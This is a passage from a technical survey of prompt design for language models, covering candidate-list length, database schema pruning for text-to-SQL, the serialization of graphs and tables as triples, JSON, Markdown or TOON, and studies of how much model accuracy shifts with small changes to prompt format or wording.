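Haffoudhi and colleagues measured both parts of the formula. As their system showed the model more candidates, recall rose but the model chose less accurately, and overall accuracy peaked at around ten candidates for every model. The best length depends on how well the model handles a long list. When they skipped the ranking step and showed all 64 candidates, Qwen3-4B's average score fell from 68.0% to 62.1% and Qwen3-30B's from 76.8% to 72.4%. Magistral-Small scored 83.1% either way.

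Those scores cover only the 68% of names for which the initial search found the right entry. Over all names, Magistral-Small's accuracy was therefore about 56%, and an error-free language model could have reached only 68%. The ranking step can also lose right answers before the language model sees the list. On one of the fan wikis, it kept 98% of the available right answers when it cut the list to ten, but on scientific acronyms, where the full lists average about 200 entries, it kept only 63%.

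A cap on the number of relations, like the limit of fifty in Shan and Luo's controller, can do the same damage without anyone noticing. Suppose the controller sorts the relations alphabetically before it applies the cap, and the question asks where an actor was born. The relation names in Freebase begin with a subject area, so part of the sorted list might look like this:

```
award.award_nominee.award_nominations
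film.actor.film
people.person.place_of_birth
tv.tv_actor.starring_roles
```

If the actor has 80 relations and 55 of them come before "people.person.place_of_birth", the cap removes the relation needed to answer the question. The model might then choose a film relation, which would look like a reasoning mistake in the log. The error would also be systematic. Famous people tend to have more relations, so the cap would remove the birthplace for many of them but keep it for obscure people. Ranking the relations by similarity to the question before applying the cap would make this less likely. Logging how often the right relation survives would show whether it still happens.

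A "none of these" option lets the model report that the answer is missing, and the program can then show the rest of the list or run a wider search. Suppose a filter keeps the answer 85% of the time, so the short list from the earlier example gives 68% accuracy. If the model correctly says "none of these" in 30% of the cases where the filter drops the answer, and the program then shows it the full list, accuracy rises by 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.70, or about 3 points. The total of about 71% would beat the full list's 70%, provided the model rarely rejects a short list that contains the answer.

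Shan and Luo's prompt lets the model reply STOP, but this closes the path both when the model has found the answer and when it finds no suitable relation. The controller can't distinguish the two cases, so STOP isn't a substitute for a separate "no suitable relation" reply.

Models often fail to use a "none" option when they should. Haffoudhi and colleagues tested this option in a task that required matching descriptions of job skills to a standard list. Of the 1,824 descriptions, 813 had no match. With the better of two search methods, Magistral-Small correctly answered "none" for only 5.4% of these, and Qwen3-30B for 28.0%. Always answering "none" would have scored 44.6% overall, better than any version of the system. Moving the option to the end of the list or to a random position made little difference.

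Qwen3-30B detected more of the cases where the correct match was missing, 39.1%, when a cruder search supplied the candidates. The cruder search probably returned less plausible candidates, which would be easier to reject. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because a better filter leaves out fewer correct answers but makes each omission harder to detect.

### Pruning a database schema

This problem is harder in text-to-SQL, because a query often needs several columns and losing one can ruin it. Schema linking selects the tables and columns given to the model. If a query needs five columns and this step has an independent 97% chance of keeping each one, it keeps all five only 86% of the time.

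Maamari and colleagues argue that the strongest models no longer need schema filtering when the whole schema fits in the prompt. They tested four filters on BIRD, where about 95% of the columns in a full schema are irrelevant to a typical question. The most aggressive filter, which chose tables first and then columns within them, reduced the irrelevant share to 10% but kept every needed column for only 77% of questions. The most cautious filter, which judged each column separately and added keyword matches, kept every needed column for 90% of questions, but 82% of the columns it kept were irrelevant.

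The effect of filtering depended on the model that wrote the SQL. Llama-3.1-8B improved with at least one filter, GPT-4o-mini barely changed, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse with every filter. In a complete system that also corrected its own queries, the table-first filter lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-4o from 67.3% to 62.6%.

Missing columns can't fully explain these losses. A filter that judged each column separately, without the keyword matches, kept everything needed for 89% of questions, compared with 77% for the table-first filter. Yet it gave lower SQL accuracy with all three models tested in the complete system, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 55.8%. The test was also small, probably about 147 questions, since the scores move in steps of about 0.68 points. The drop from 67.3% to 62.6% therefore amounts to about seven questions.

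Nahid, Rafiei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Schema Linking*, reached the opposite conclusion with a better filter. Their program runs two searches, one for relevant tables and then columns, the other for columns and then their tables, and keeps everything either search finds. They also tested a perfect schema, which contains only what the reference query uses. In the table, the break-even recall is the full-schema accuracy divided by the perfect-schema accuracy.

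| Model | Full schema | Filtered schema | Perfect schema | Break-even recall | Filter's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.7% | 51.1% | 56.8% | 80% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.1% | 57.9% | 60.7% | 86% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 53.8% | 56.8% | 63.8% | 84% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.1% | 40.2% | 48.4% | 77% | 85% |

All four filters are above their break-even point, and all four models improved. Multiplying the perfect-schema accuracy by the filter's recall predicts each filtered score to within two points. This assumes that Nahid and colleagues define recall as Maamari and colleagues do, as the share of questions for which the filter keeps every needed column. Nahid and colleagues' scores by difficulty level imply slightly lower filtered totals for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, about 49.7% and 56.0%, but both models still gain about four points.

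The same break-even figures help explain Maamari and colleagues' results. Their most aggressive filter has a recall of 77%, which would be below the break-even point for three of these four models and almost exactly at it for Qwen. Their most cautious filter has enough recall, but it keeps so many irrelevant columns that the model gets little of the benefit of a perfect schema.

The break-even recall also rises as models get better at ignoring irrelevant columns. If a strong model scored 75% with the full schema and 78% with only the needed columns, a filter would need 96% recall to match the full schema. So the two papers are compatible. Filtering helped when irrelevant columns greatly reduced a model's accuracy and the filter rarely dropped a needed column, but hurt when a strong model had little to gain and the filter often dropped one.

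### Choosing how much to prune

A missing column usually does more harm than an irrelevant one, so the filter should favor recall. Glass, Eyceoz and colleagues (2025), in *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL*, trained a filter that estimates how likely each column is to be relevant, so a designer can set the threshold. On the test questions from Spider, an older benchmark with smaller schemas, accuracy was 77.3% with the full schema and 81.4% with the filtered one. It reached 83.0% when the prompt also included each column's probable use, such as sorting or joining tables, so part of the higher score came from added information.

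Glass and colleagues then varied the threshold and compared two ways of scoring the filter. Both belong to a family of measures that combine precision P and recall R:

```
F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)
```

The Fβ score is the ordinary F1 score when β = 1, and it weights recall far more than precision when β = 6. Across the thresholds, the filter's F6 score had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the accuracy of the final SQL, compared with −0.62 for its F1 score. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 would therefore tend to make the final SQL less accurate.

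When the filter missed at least one needed column, between 16% and 39% of the queries still returned the right result, depending on the version of Spider. In some cases the model supplied a fact that the missing table would have provided, such as a city's airport code. In others it produced the column's name without being shown it, or the query gave the right result by chance. If a quarter of such queries succeed, the break-even recall in the earlier example falls from 87.5% to (0.70 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25), or about 82%. The 16% to 39% range comes from only 24 to 55 questions per version, so Glass and colleagues' results are better evidence that some queries succeed without a needed column than for any exact adjustment to the break-even recall.

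A filter can also be worthwhile because it saves tokens. In *DecoSearch*, Schafir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed the filter from a system running DeepSeek-V3 and tested it on 770 BIRD questions. Accuracy fell from 69.5% to 67.7%, a difference of about 14 questions that could be due to chance. Token use rose from 2.9 million to 18.1 million, or from about 3,800 to 23,500 tokens per question. The schema goes into several prompts for each question, so filtering it once shortens all of them. For this system, saving tokens is a stronger reason to filter than improving accuracy.

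Very large schemas may have to be shortened. *ProSPy* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Spider 2.0, a benchmark of business databases whose schemas can be too big for one prompt. Its program splits the schema into batches that fit. The model removes irrelevant tables from each batch over several rounds, then removes columns from the tables that remain. With Claude Opus 4.5, the complete system correctly answered 60.5% of the questions in the benchmark's Snowflake version.

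That score doesn't show that pruning helped, because the experiment has no version without it. Replacing the model that prunes gives better evidence. Accuracy was 40.0% when GLM-5 did everything and 51.7% when Claude and GLM-5 were combined, apparently with Claude pruning and GLM-5 doing the rest. The same change with DeepSeek V3.2 raised accuracy only from 40.8% to 43.5%, so how much a better filter helps evidently depends on the model it is paired with.

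Yang and colleagues accept a lower recall in return for a much smaller schema. Their filter kept every needed table for 88% of questions, and on average 86% of the tables it kept were needed. An older filter, RSL-SQL, kept every needed table for 98% of questions, but only 31% of the tables it kept were needed. Nobody has run the same SQL-writing system after each filter, so it isn't clear which trade-off is better for schemas of this size. Jin and Zhu found annotation errors in this benchmark, so such a test would need corrected reference answers.

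A program can avoid some of the loss by retrying with the full schema or the next batch of tables when a query fails. This works only when the program can detect the failure. If the filter removes the column that records whether an order was canceled, the model can still write a valid query that counts every order, and the database will return a number without an error. Asking the model to list any conditions in the question that it couldn't match to a column might catch some of these cases, but the "none of these" results suggest that models often won't report what is missing.

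## Writing out a graph or table: triples, sentences and JSON

Once a program has chosen the relations, rows or columns for a prompt, it still has to write them as text. Here are six facts about three cities, first as triples:

```
(Warsaw, country, Poland)
(Warsaw, river, Vistula)
(Krakow, country, Poland)
(Krakow, river, Vistula)
(Vienna, country, Austria)
(Vienna, river, Danube)
```

The same facts as sentences:

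```
Warsaw is in Poland and lies on the Vistula. Krakow is in Poland and lies on the Vistula. Vienna is in Austria and lies on the Danube.
```

As a table in Markdown, a light markup for plain text:

```
| city | country | river |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Poland | Vistula |
| Krakow | Poland | Vistula |
| Vienna | Austria | Danube |
```

And as JSON:

```
[{"city": "Warsaw", "country": "Poland", "river": "Vistula"},
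 {"city": "Krakow", "country": "Poland", "river": "Vistula"},
 {"city": "Vienna", "country": "Austria", "river": "Danube"}]
```

CSV, another common notation, is roughly the Markdown table with commas instead of pipes and no divider line. The token counts below are estimates, because each family of models splits text differently.

| Notation | Tokens for three cities | Tokens for each further city |
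|---|---|---|
| CSV | 35 | 10 |
| Markdown | 40 | 10 |
| Sentences | 40 | 13 |
| Triples | 55 | 18 |
| JSON | 70 | 22 |

CSV and Markdown give the column names once, while JSON repeats them for every city. For 100 cities, CSV would need about 1,000 tokens and JSON about 2,200.

### What each notation makes easy

JSON puts each value next to its label, so a model can find Vienna's river by reading one line. In the Markdown table, it has to match the third value in Vienna's row to the third heading, which is easy with three columns but harder with thirty.

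Triples are better than tables for following links. To record that the Vistula flows into the Baltic Sea, a program adds one triple, and the shared name "Vistula" connects it to Warsaw and Krakow. With a table, the program has to add either a second table or a new column that repeats "Baltic Sea" for both cities.

Counting cities is easiest when each city has its own row. The triples take up six lines, so a model that counts lines gets the wrong answer.

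All four notations also put the facts in an order, even when the order means nothing. In the example above, the choice to put Warsaw first was arbitrary.

### Triples against sentences

Dai and colleagues' finding that models do better with shuffled triples than with prose rests on two experiments. In one, a trained text generator turned graph facts into sentences. On 2,000 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, which draws on the public knowledge graph Wikidata, ChatGPT scored 50.8% with triples, 21.1% with the generated sentences and 16.4% with no facts.

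The sentences barely helped, which suggests that they left out many of the needed facts. *A Systematic Exploration of Knowledge Graph Alignment with Large Language Models* (Tian, Xing and colleagues, 2025) used the same text generator and found that it often omitted facts or invented them.

Dai and colleagues anticipated this objection, so their other experiment used human-written Wikipedia articles and triples that annotators had extracted from them. On one-hop questions, GPT-4o scored 29.2% with the articles and 73.4% with the triples. On two-hop questions, the scores were 14.8% and 19.5%.

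This comparison also puts the articles at a disadvantage. The researchers made the questions by inserting the triples into templates, so a one-hop question closely resembles a triple with one name missing. An article may express the same relation in other words or spread it over several sentences. The experiment shows that models benefit when someone has already extracted the relevant facts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of notation.

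Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, kept the words closer to constant. For each of 125 questions, a program wrote out about 50 Wikidata triples in seven notations, and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered from them. The "prose" version is the triples without brackets, as in "Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea." Another version puts the same words in a table with pipes. These two versions and three technical notations all scored between 0.580 and 0.589 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The big gap between triples and sentences disappears when the sentences contain the same words.

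Sentences can still help or mislead in particular cases. *OMNIA* (2026) describes a system that asks models whether a proposed graph fact is true. It reports that sentences raised accuracy by more than 5% on one dataset, but triples worked better on another, whose entities are named by dictionary codes. On the second dataset, a model changed its answer to "true" when the system reworded a triple as "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree".

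### Notations that drop the names

The other two notations in Canedo's test, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, scored only 0.503 and 0.495. Both identify relations by Wikidata's codes, so "award received" becomes P166. A model that doesn't know a code gets less information, so these lower scores aren't evidence of sensitivity to form.

On one-hop questions, the spread was 0.234 across all seven notations and 0.021 across the five that, according to Canedo, include readable relation names. Missing names are a plausible explanation for the wider spread. But Turtle, a standard graph notation, is one of those five, and its printed example also shows only codes for the relations. Turtle had the highest score of all, so if the prompts looked like the example, missing names can't explain the whole gap. Testing JSON-LD with names added would help show how much they matter, but Canedo didn't run that version.

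The spread was only 0.036 on three-hop questions, but those came from a different question set, and for most questions in that set the 50 triples didn't include the answer. Notation can't help a model find a missing answer, so the small spread doesn't show that notation stops mattering when questions get harder.

Length didn't predict accuracy in this test. The prose version scored almost the same as N-Triples, which writes every entity and relation as a web address, but used nearly three-quarters fewer tokens (an average of 644, compared with 2,383).

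### When the task is the shape of the graph

Other experiments use artificial graphs of numbered nodes and ask about their structure, such as the number of links or the shortest route between two nodes. *Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) compared nine ways of describing such graphs, using five versions of Google's PaLM model. The descriptions varied the names and the framing as well as the notation, for example by presenting linked nodes as friends. Canedo cites accuracy differences of 4.8% to 61.8%.

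Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, separated these factors and tested models on 49 tasks with 100 graphs each. A triangle of three nodes could appear in any of these forms:

```
Edge list:         (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3)
Adjacency list:    1: 2, 3    2: 1, 3    3: 1, 2
Adjacency matrix:  0 1 1 / 1 0 1 / 1 1 0
```

All three contain the same information, but a model has to process them differently. To count the links, it can count the pairs in the edge list, but this adjacency list includes each link twice. Accordingly, switching to adjacency lists lowered scores most on tasks that involve counting links. Scores were often even lower with matrices. Matrices also grow quickly, since a graph with 19 nodes needs 361 entries even if it has few links.

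Herbst and colleagues then kept the edge list and changed only its syntax, using plain text, JSON and the code conventions of two programming libraries, NetworkX and PyG. The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 88% with every version except PyG. Qwen2.5-7B did best with JSON, at 34%. The most sensitive were the G1 models, which other researchers had made by training small Qwen models on graph problems. Their accuracy varied across the four versions with a standard deviation of about 10 points, compared with 3.5 for gpt-oss-120B and about 6 for the original Qwen models. Most of the G1 models' variation came from PyG, but both also did best on average with the notation used in their training. Training on a single notation can apparently make a model better at a task but also more sensitive to how the task is written.

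### The order of triples and rows

Canedo tested two kinds of prompt: one listed the triples leading to the answer before the other triples, and one scattered them at random. Over 3,000 trials, the difference was 0.006, and it stayed negligible with 200 triples. However, Herbst and colleagues found that shuffling an edge list lowered accuracy, especially for the G1 models.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. A question about a named university requires only a few triples, which a model can find by name wherever they are. To trace a route through numbered nodes, a model needs each node's links, and a sorted list keeps most of those together. This would also explain why shuffling an adjacency list did less harm, since each node's neighbors stay on one line. Herbst and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ge and colleagues in which random orders did worse than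 orders that follow the links. Listing all of a node's neighbors before moving outward worked better for local questions, and following one route to its end worked better for questions about the whole graph.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 ways of ordering triples on 15 models. No order suited every model, not even the common one that puts the triples most similar to the question first. Some of the orders sort triples by similarity to the correct answer, which a working system doesn't have, so any gain from those orders couldn't be achieved in practice.

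The order of triples can also carry information. Dai and colleagues sorted triples by estimated relevance, then tried printing the relevance score beside each one. On LC-QuAD 2.0, adding the printed scores raised ChatGPT's result from 50.0% to 52.5% but lowered that of the small model Vicuna-7B from 35.7% to 26.1%. The printed scores are extra information, so this isn't a test of form, but it shows that a hint that helps one model can make another perform worse.

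The same caution applies to the rows of a table. If a program sorts orders from largest to smallest, the model can find the largest order by reading the first row, without comparing amounts. A fair test of row order would shuffle only tables whose order has no meaning, and would leave out questions about position, such as "What is in the third row?"

### Tables in HTML, Markdown and CSV

*Table Meets LLM* (Sui et al., 2023) reports an early comparison of table notations. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) cites it as evidence that the choice of notation significantly affects how well models understand a table's structure.

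Recent comparisons mostly find smaller differences. Kim, Kang and Jung's *LTEM* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions about 1,089 synthetic tables. LTEM is their own extension of Markdown.

| Notation | Accuracy | Tokens per table |
|---|---|---|
| LTEM | 81.3% | 228 |
| HTML | 81.2% | 392 |
| Markdown | 81.0% | 217 |
| CSV | 80.8% | 149 |
| LaTeX | 77.7% | 227 |

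LaTeX, a typesetting language, did worse partly because 2.7% of the replies were unusable, compared with about 0.1% for the other formats. Qwen3-235B had particular trouble with LaTeX. On real tables from Wikipedia and statistical reports, LaTeX scored almost the same as HTML (29.2% and 29.5%).

It is surprising that CSV lost almost nothing, because more than half of the synthetic tables have merged cells, which CSV and Markdown can't represent. HTML can record, for example, that the heading "Revenue" covers both the Q1 and Q2 columns.

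The way Kim and colleagues chose their questions may explain this result. They kept a question only if two small models both gave the same answer as the model that wrote it. This removes many faulty questions, but probably also those that require careful reading of merged headings. The result is therefore good evidence that notation matters little for easy questions, but weaker evidence that a program can safely flatten a complicated table.

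The token count for LTEM also leaves out the instructions that explain the notation. In a separate test of writing tables, those instructions appear to have added about 260 tokens to the prompt. If the instructions for reading tables are as long, LTEM would use more tokens than HTML for a single table of this size and would save tokens only when the prompt contains several tables.

Other recent tests give no consistent winner:

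- *TeleTables* (2026) uses tables from telecommunications. Qwen2.5-32B scored 85.6% with HTML and 83.6% with either JSON or Markdown, though Markdown needed 42% fewer tokens than HTML. Including all three versions in one prompt didn't substantially beat the best pair.
- *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) reports that Markdown changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +4.7 points relative to HTML on two sets of document questions. It saved only 8–17% of the tokens, probably because the prompts also contained the documents' ordinary text.
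- In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), HTML beat a version of Markdown that keeps nested headings in 7 of 11 agents. A fair coin would land heads at least 7 times in 11 tosses about 27% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown.
- *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found JSON slightly more accurate than LaTeX and Markdown, at a higher token cost.

### Notations designed to save tokens

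Several new notations try to keep JSON's structure without its repetition. The best known is probably TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation), which would write the three cities like this:

```
cities[3]{city,country,river}:
  Warsaw,Poland,Vistula
  Krakow,Poland,Vistula
  Vienna,Austria,Danube
```

This holds the same information as the JSON version in about 45 tokens instead of 70. An alternative called TRON defines a shared structure once and refers to it by name.

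Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, tested TOON and TRON in agents that call software tools, using five configurations of open models. When the agents read tool descriptions and results in the new notation but still wrote their calls in JSON, TOON reduced total tokens by 2–18% and TRON by 0–27%. TRON's effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14. The largest token saving and the largest accuracy loss both came from Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned off. Kutschka and Geiger recommend TRON as a drop-in replacement for JSON, but a possible loss of 14 points is a good reason to test it first.

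The effect also varied between tasks within a single model. With TOON, Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy fell from 89% to 53% on one group of tool-calling tasks and rose by 13 points on another.

The agents saved fewer tokens when they also had to write in the new notation. Malformed calls forced them to retry, and Qwen3-32B used 8–11% more tokens than with JSON in three of its four combinations of reasoning mode and notation. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) likewise found that the instructions for teaching a model TOON often offset much of the token saving on short outputs, and that plain JSON was the most accurate.

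A smaller file can take more tokens to read. McMillan stored a database schema in four notations and let agents search the files for what they needed to write SQL. The TOON files were about 25% smaller than those in YAML, a notation based on indentation, but the agents used 38% more tokens with them. The agents lacked the right search terms for TOON, and in the worst case an agent made 16 searches, compared with 3 for YAML. Putting the whole schema in the prompt should avoid this problem. McMillan's TOON uses keywords such as TABLE and COL, unlike the layout that Kutschka and Geiger describe, so the two tests don't cover quite the same notation.

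### Does the best notation carry over?

Averaged over 11 models, McMillan's agents scored 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with either JSON or TOON, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.48). The format made a much larger difference for some individual models.

| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 72% | 73% | 75% |
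| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 80% | 79% | 70% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 58% | 71% | 51% | 63% |

McMillan ran each test once, so some of these gaps are noise. Llama-4-Maverick may also struggle more with searching files than with reading JSON, because it averaged 74.8% when the prompt contained the full schema.

Stronger models generally varied less. The three leading models had spreads of 1.8 to 5.4 points, compared with 9.8 to 20.1 for the open models. Canedo found the same pattern with graphs, where the spread across notations was 0.062 for the stronger three models and 0.160 for the weaker three. But a strong model can still do better with one format, as the Claude models did with Markdown in *OfficeQA Pro*.

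Tian and colleagues asked whether a ranking of notations carries over between datasets. For Llama-2-7B, the rankings on three sets of questions had an average overlap score of 0.65. This score measures how similar two rankings are, with extra weight on the top places, and 1 means they are identical. It isn't a probability, although Tian and colleagues interpret it as a 65% chance that the best notation stays best.

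They also report that better choices of notation and graph structure improved four models by 7.3% on average. That figure equals the average gain, in percentage points, from taking each model's best result among nine variations, apparently on the same test questions. Adding a reversed copy of every link was the best variation for Llama-3-8B, raising its score by 10.8 points, but it lowered Llama-2-7B's score by 4.0 points. Combining each model's best format, order and triple template gives an average gain of only 4.8 points.

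Each of the three choices raised ChatGPT's score when used alone, by 1.7 to 3.8 points, but using all three together lowered it from 76.1% to 75.1%. ChatGPT answered only about 289 questions, so that drop amounts to three answers and even the largest gain to eleven.

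## The case that models are unstable under changes of format

Many researchers think that models react strongly even to edits as small as removing a colon or putting a label in capitals, which change far less of a prompt than converting a table from JSON to Markdown does. On this view, a score from a single prompt is weak evidence of what a model can do, because an equally sensible prompt might have produced a quite different score. Comparisons between models are just as doubtful, since an edit that helps one model may hurt another. The same problem affects experiments on context, because adding the path to a prompt also changes its layout.

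The concern grew out of work in 2021 on few-shot prompts, which show the model a few solved examples before the real question. Reordering the examples doesn't change the information in them, but Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that the order could determine whether a model came close to the best published results or did no better than random guessing. The problem occurred at every model size and with different sets of examples, and a good order for one model wasn't reliably good for another. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found similar instability in GPT-3. Its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points with the order of the examples, according to *Order Matters* (2025).

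### A grammar of equivalent formats

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only the punctuation, spacing, capitals and numbering. Their program, FormatSpread, generates many formats for the same prompt and searches for the best and the worst.

The formats come from a grammar that the researchers wrote by hand. Its basic unit is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Question", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar joins fields with a spacer, which might be a comma or a line break. It can also number a list of fields in several styles. A prompt for choosing a relation could take either of these forms:

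```
Question: <text>
Relation (A): <text>
Relation (B): <text>
Answer: <text>
```

```
QUESTION - <text>, RELATION [i] - <text>, RELATION [ii] - <text>, ANSWER - <text>
```

Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields in the same order, with the same descriptors, so "Question" can become "QUESTION" but not "Query". If the numbering changes from A and B to I and II, the program makes the same change in the instruction, so that the instruction mentions only labels that appear in the prompt. Other rules exclude clumsy combinations, but few people would write some of the remaining formats, such as those with double or triple colons.

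### Finding the best and worst format

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 model answers for a single task. FormatSpread saves most of this work by treating the formats like slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler looking for the best machine should soon stop feeding coins to the bad ones. The program does this with a method called Thompson sampling:

1. It picks a random set of formats from the grammar. For each one, it keeps a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and describes how likely each possible accuracy is. The mean of the distribution is α / (α + β), and it starts at the accuracy of the task's original format.
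2. It draws one random value from each distribution and selects the format with the highest draw.
3. It tests that format on a small batch of new questions, then adds the number of right answers to α and the number of wrong answers to β.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used half of its budget.
5. It spends the other half looking for the worst format, now selecting the lowest draw each time and keeping everything it has learned.
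6. It reports the spread between the best and worst formats it has found.

Suppose the original format scores 60%. Sclar and colleagues set β to 5, so α starts at 7.5 and the mean is 7.5 / 12.5, or 0.60. If a format then gets 14 of 20 questions right, α becomes 21.5, β becomes 11 and the mean rises to 0.66. The distribution also narrows, so later draws for this format will stay closer to 0.66. A format with few tests keeps a wide distribution and will sometimes produce a high draw, so it may be tested again.

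With 51,200 answers per task, this method came within one point of the true spread among 320 formats, compared with four points when the same number of answers was divided equally among the formats.

### How much the scores moved

The main experiment covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

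Some of the median spread could be due to chance. If ten formats were equally good, with a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors on 1,000 questions, the best and worst would still differ by about five points on average. Chance should contribute less than this, because every format was tested on the same questions and many errors would coincide. Testing only ten formats also leaves out some of the extremes. In a search of 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.

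Single edits could have large effects. Each row of this table shows one task.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Label sentences A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Write "comment" and "answer" in lower case instead of capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

The task in the first row is to sort passages into four types of stereotype, so a score of 4.3% is far below what guessing would normally give. The model was probably favoring a wrong label almost every time. These scores come from comparing the probabilities of the possible labels. When Sclar and colleagues instead scored the text that the model wrote, what appear to be the same two formats ranked in the opposite order, with 61.2% for the version with colons and 33.2% for the one without.

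Format could also change which model looked better. Sclar and colleagues took cases in which one model led another by at least two points, then checked how often the other model led by at least two points under a different format. This happened 14% of the time, both for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B and for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. In 76% of the reversals for the first pair, both the original lead and the reversed one were statistically significant, so noise can't explain most of them.

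No simple rule identified good formats. When one format beat another with LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so with LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Improving a format one edit at a time didn't work either. When Sclar and colleagues made two edits in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is the rate expected if the three accuracy scores (the original and one after each edit) were in random order.

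### Rewording the instruction

Users vary their wording as well as their punctuation. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, then removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, leaving about 200 per task. It tested up to 16 open models on each paraphrase. It also used 14 tasks with paraphrases that other researchers had written by hand after the models were trained, so those wordings were probably not in the training data.

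Kendall's W measures whether the models rank in the same order under different paraphrases. It is 1 when all the rankings agree and close to 0 when they are unrelated. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder reasoning tasks, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. On one of the reasoning tasks, the model T0pp came first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Each paraphrase had only 100 test questions, so models of similar ability would sometimes have changed places by chance, which lowers W even if wording has no effect.

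In one example, changing "Write a word that excludes the letter" to "Write a word that lacks the letter" raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81% but lowered the smaller Flan-T5-large's from 54% to 12%. These scores are all multiples of 1/26, so the task apparently had one question for each letter of the alphabet, and Flan-T5-XL went from 5 right answers to 21. That change is too big to be due to chance in a single planned test, but Mizrahi and colleagues picked it from thousands of comparisons.

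Some of the lowest scores probably don't reflect a lack of ability. One task asks which of two words rhymes with a third, so guessing would score about 50%. Falcon-7B reached 74% with its best paraphrase but averaged only 17% over all of them. Models rarely score that far below chance by choosing the wrong word, so many of the replies probably contained neither option or gave the answer in a form that the marking program didn't accept. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, rose from 8% to 85% on such questions when a colon replaced the comma before the two options. The colon may also have removed an ambiguity, since it shows more clearly that the options are a separate list.

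### Good templates that don't transfer

*Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) tested whether one format works well for every model, in which case researchers could agree to use it. The study covered 21 models and four text-classification datasets. Each template had four parts: the wording around the input, the wording around the answer, the separator between the two, and the separator between examples. Combining the options for each part gave 168 or 216 possible templates, depending on the dataset.

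The researchers found each model's ten best templates out of 30 random ones, then compared the lists for pairs of models. They scored overlap by dividing the number of templates on both lists by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, and two random lists would share about three templates and score about 0.2. Only a few pairs of models scored above 0.5, which requires at least seven shared templates. Even models from the same family, with the same design and training data, often did best with different templates.

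The best templates also changed with the method used to turn a model's probabilities into a label. Voronov and colleagues compared three such methods, and the average overlap between the lists of best templates ranged from 0.23 to 0.54. At the low end, knowing the best templates for one method barely helps in choosing templates for another.

Sensitivity to format casts doubt on some published improvements to prompting. Voronov and colleagues retested two methods for choosing better examples, each of which had originally been tested with a single, different template. Averaged over ten templates, one method usually raised accuracy, but its results still varied widely. The other varied less but did worse than choosing examples at random. The original gains may have come partly from a favorable template, although the retest also differed from the original experiments in other ways.

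Averaging over templates helped much more consistently. This method runs the same question through five templates, averages the probability of each label and picks the highest. On movie reviews, it raised Llama 2 70B's score from 83% to 95% and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 1. The model evidently could do the task, and the errors from different templates partly canceled out. Averaging takes five times as many model calls as using a single template.

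### Measuring likelihood instead of accuracy

Accuracy can hide instability. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a prompt scores 0%, and so does a model that gives a different wrong answer each time. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, therefore ignore whether answers are right and measure how much their probabilities change. Let x₁ to x_N be versions of one prompt, y_j the model's reply to version x_j, and L_j the length of that reply in tokens. The sensitivity for this set of prompts is

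```
average over all pairs i ≠ j of   | log P(y_j | x_i) − log P(y_j | x_j) | / L_j
```

POSIX, their prompt sensitivity index, is the mean of this value over a dataset. Suppose a model gives the one-token answer "Vistula" under two layouts of a question, with a probability of 0.90 under one and 0.45 under the other. Accuracy is the same under both, so the spread is zero. The index is log(0.90 / 0.45), or 0.69, because the change halved the probability.

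Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MMLU's exam questions and Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests. For each prompt, they compared 20 layouts, 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with spelling mistakes. These are the results for the four models without chat training.

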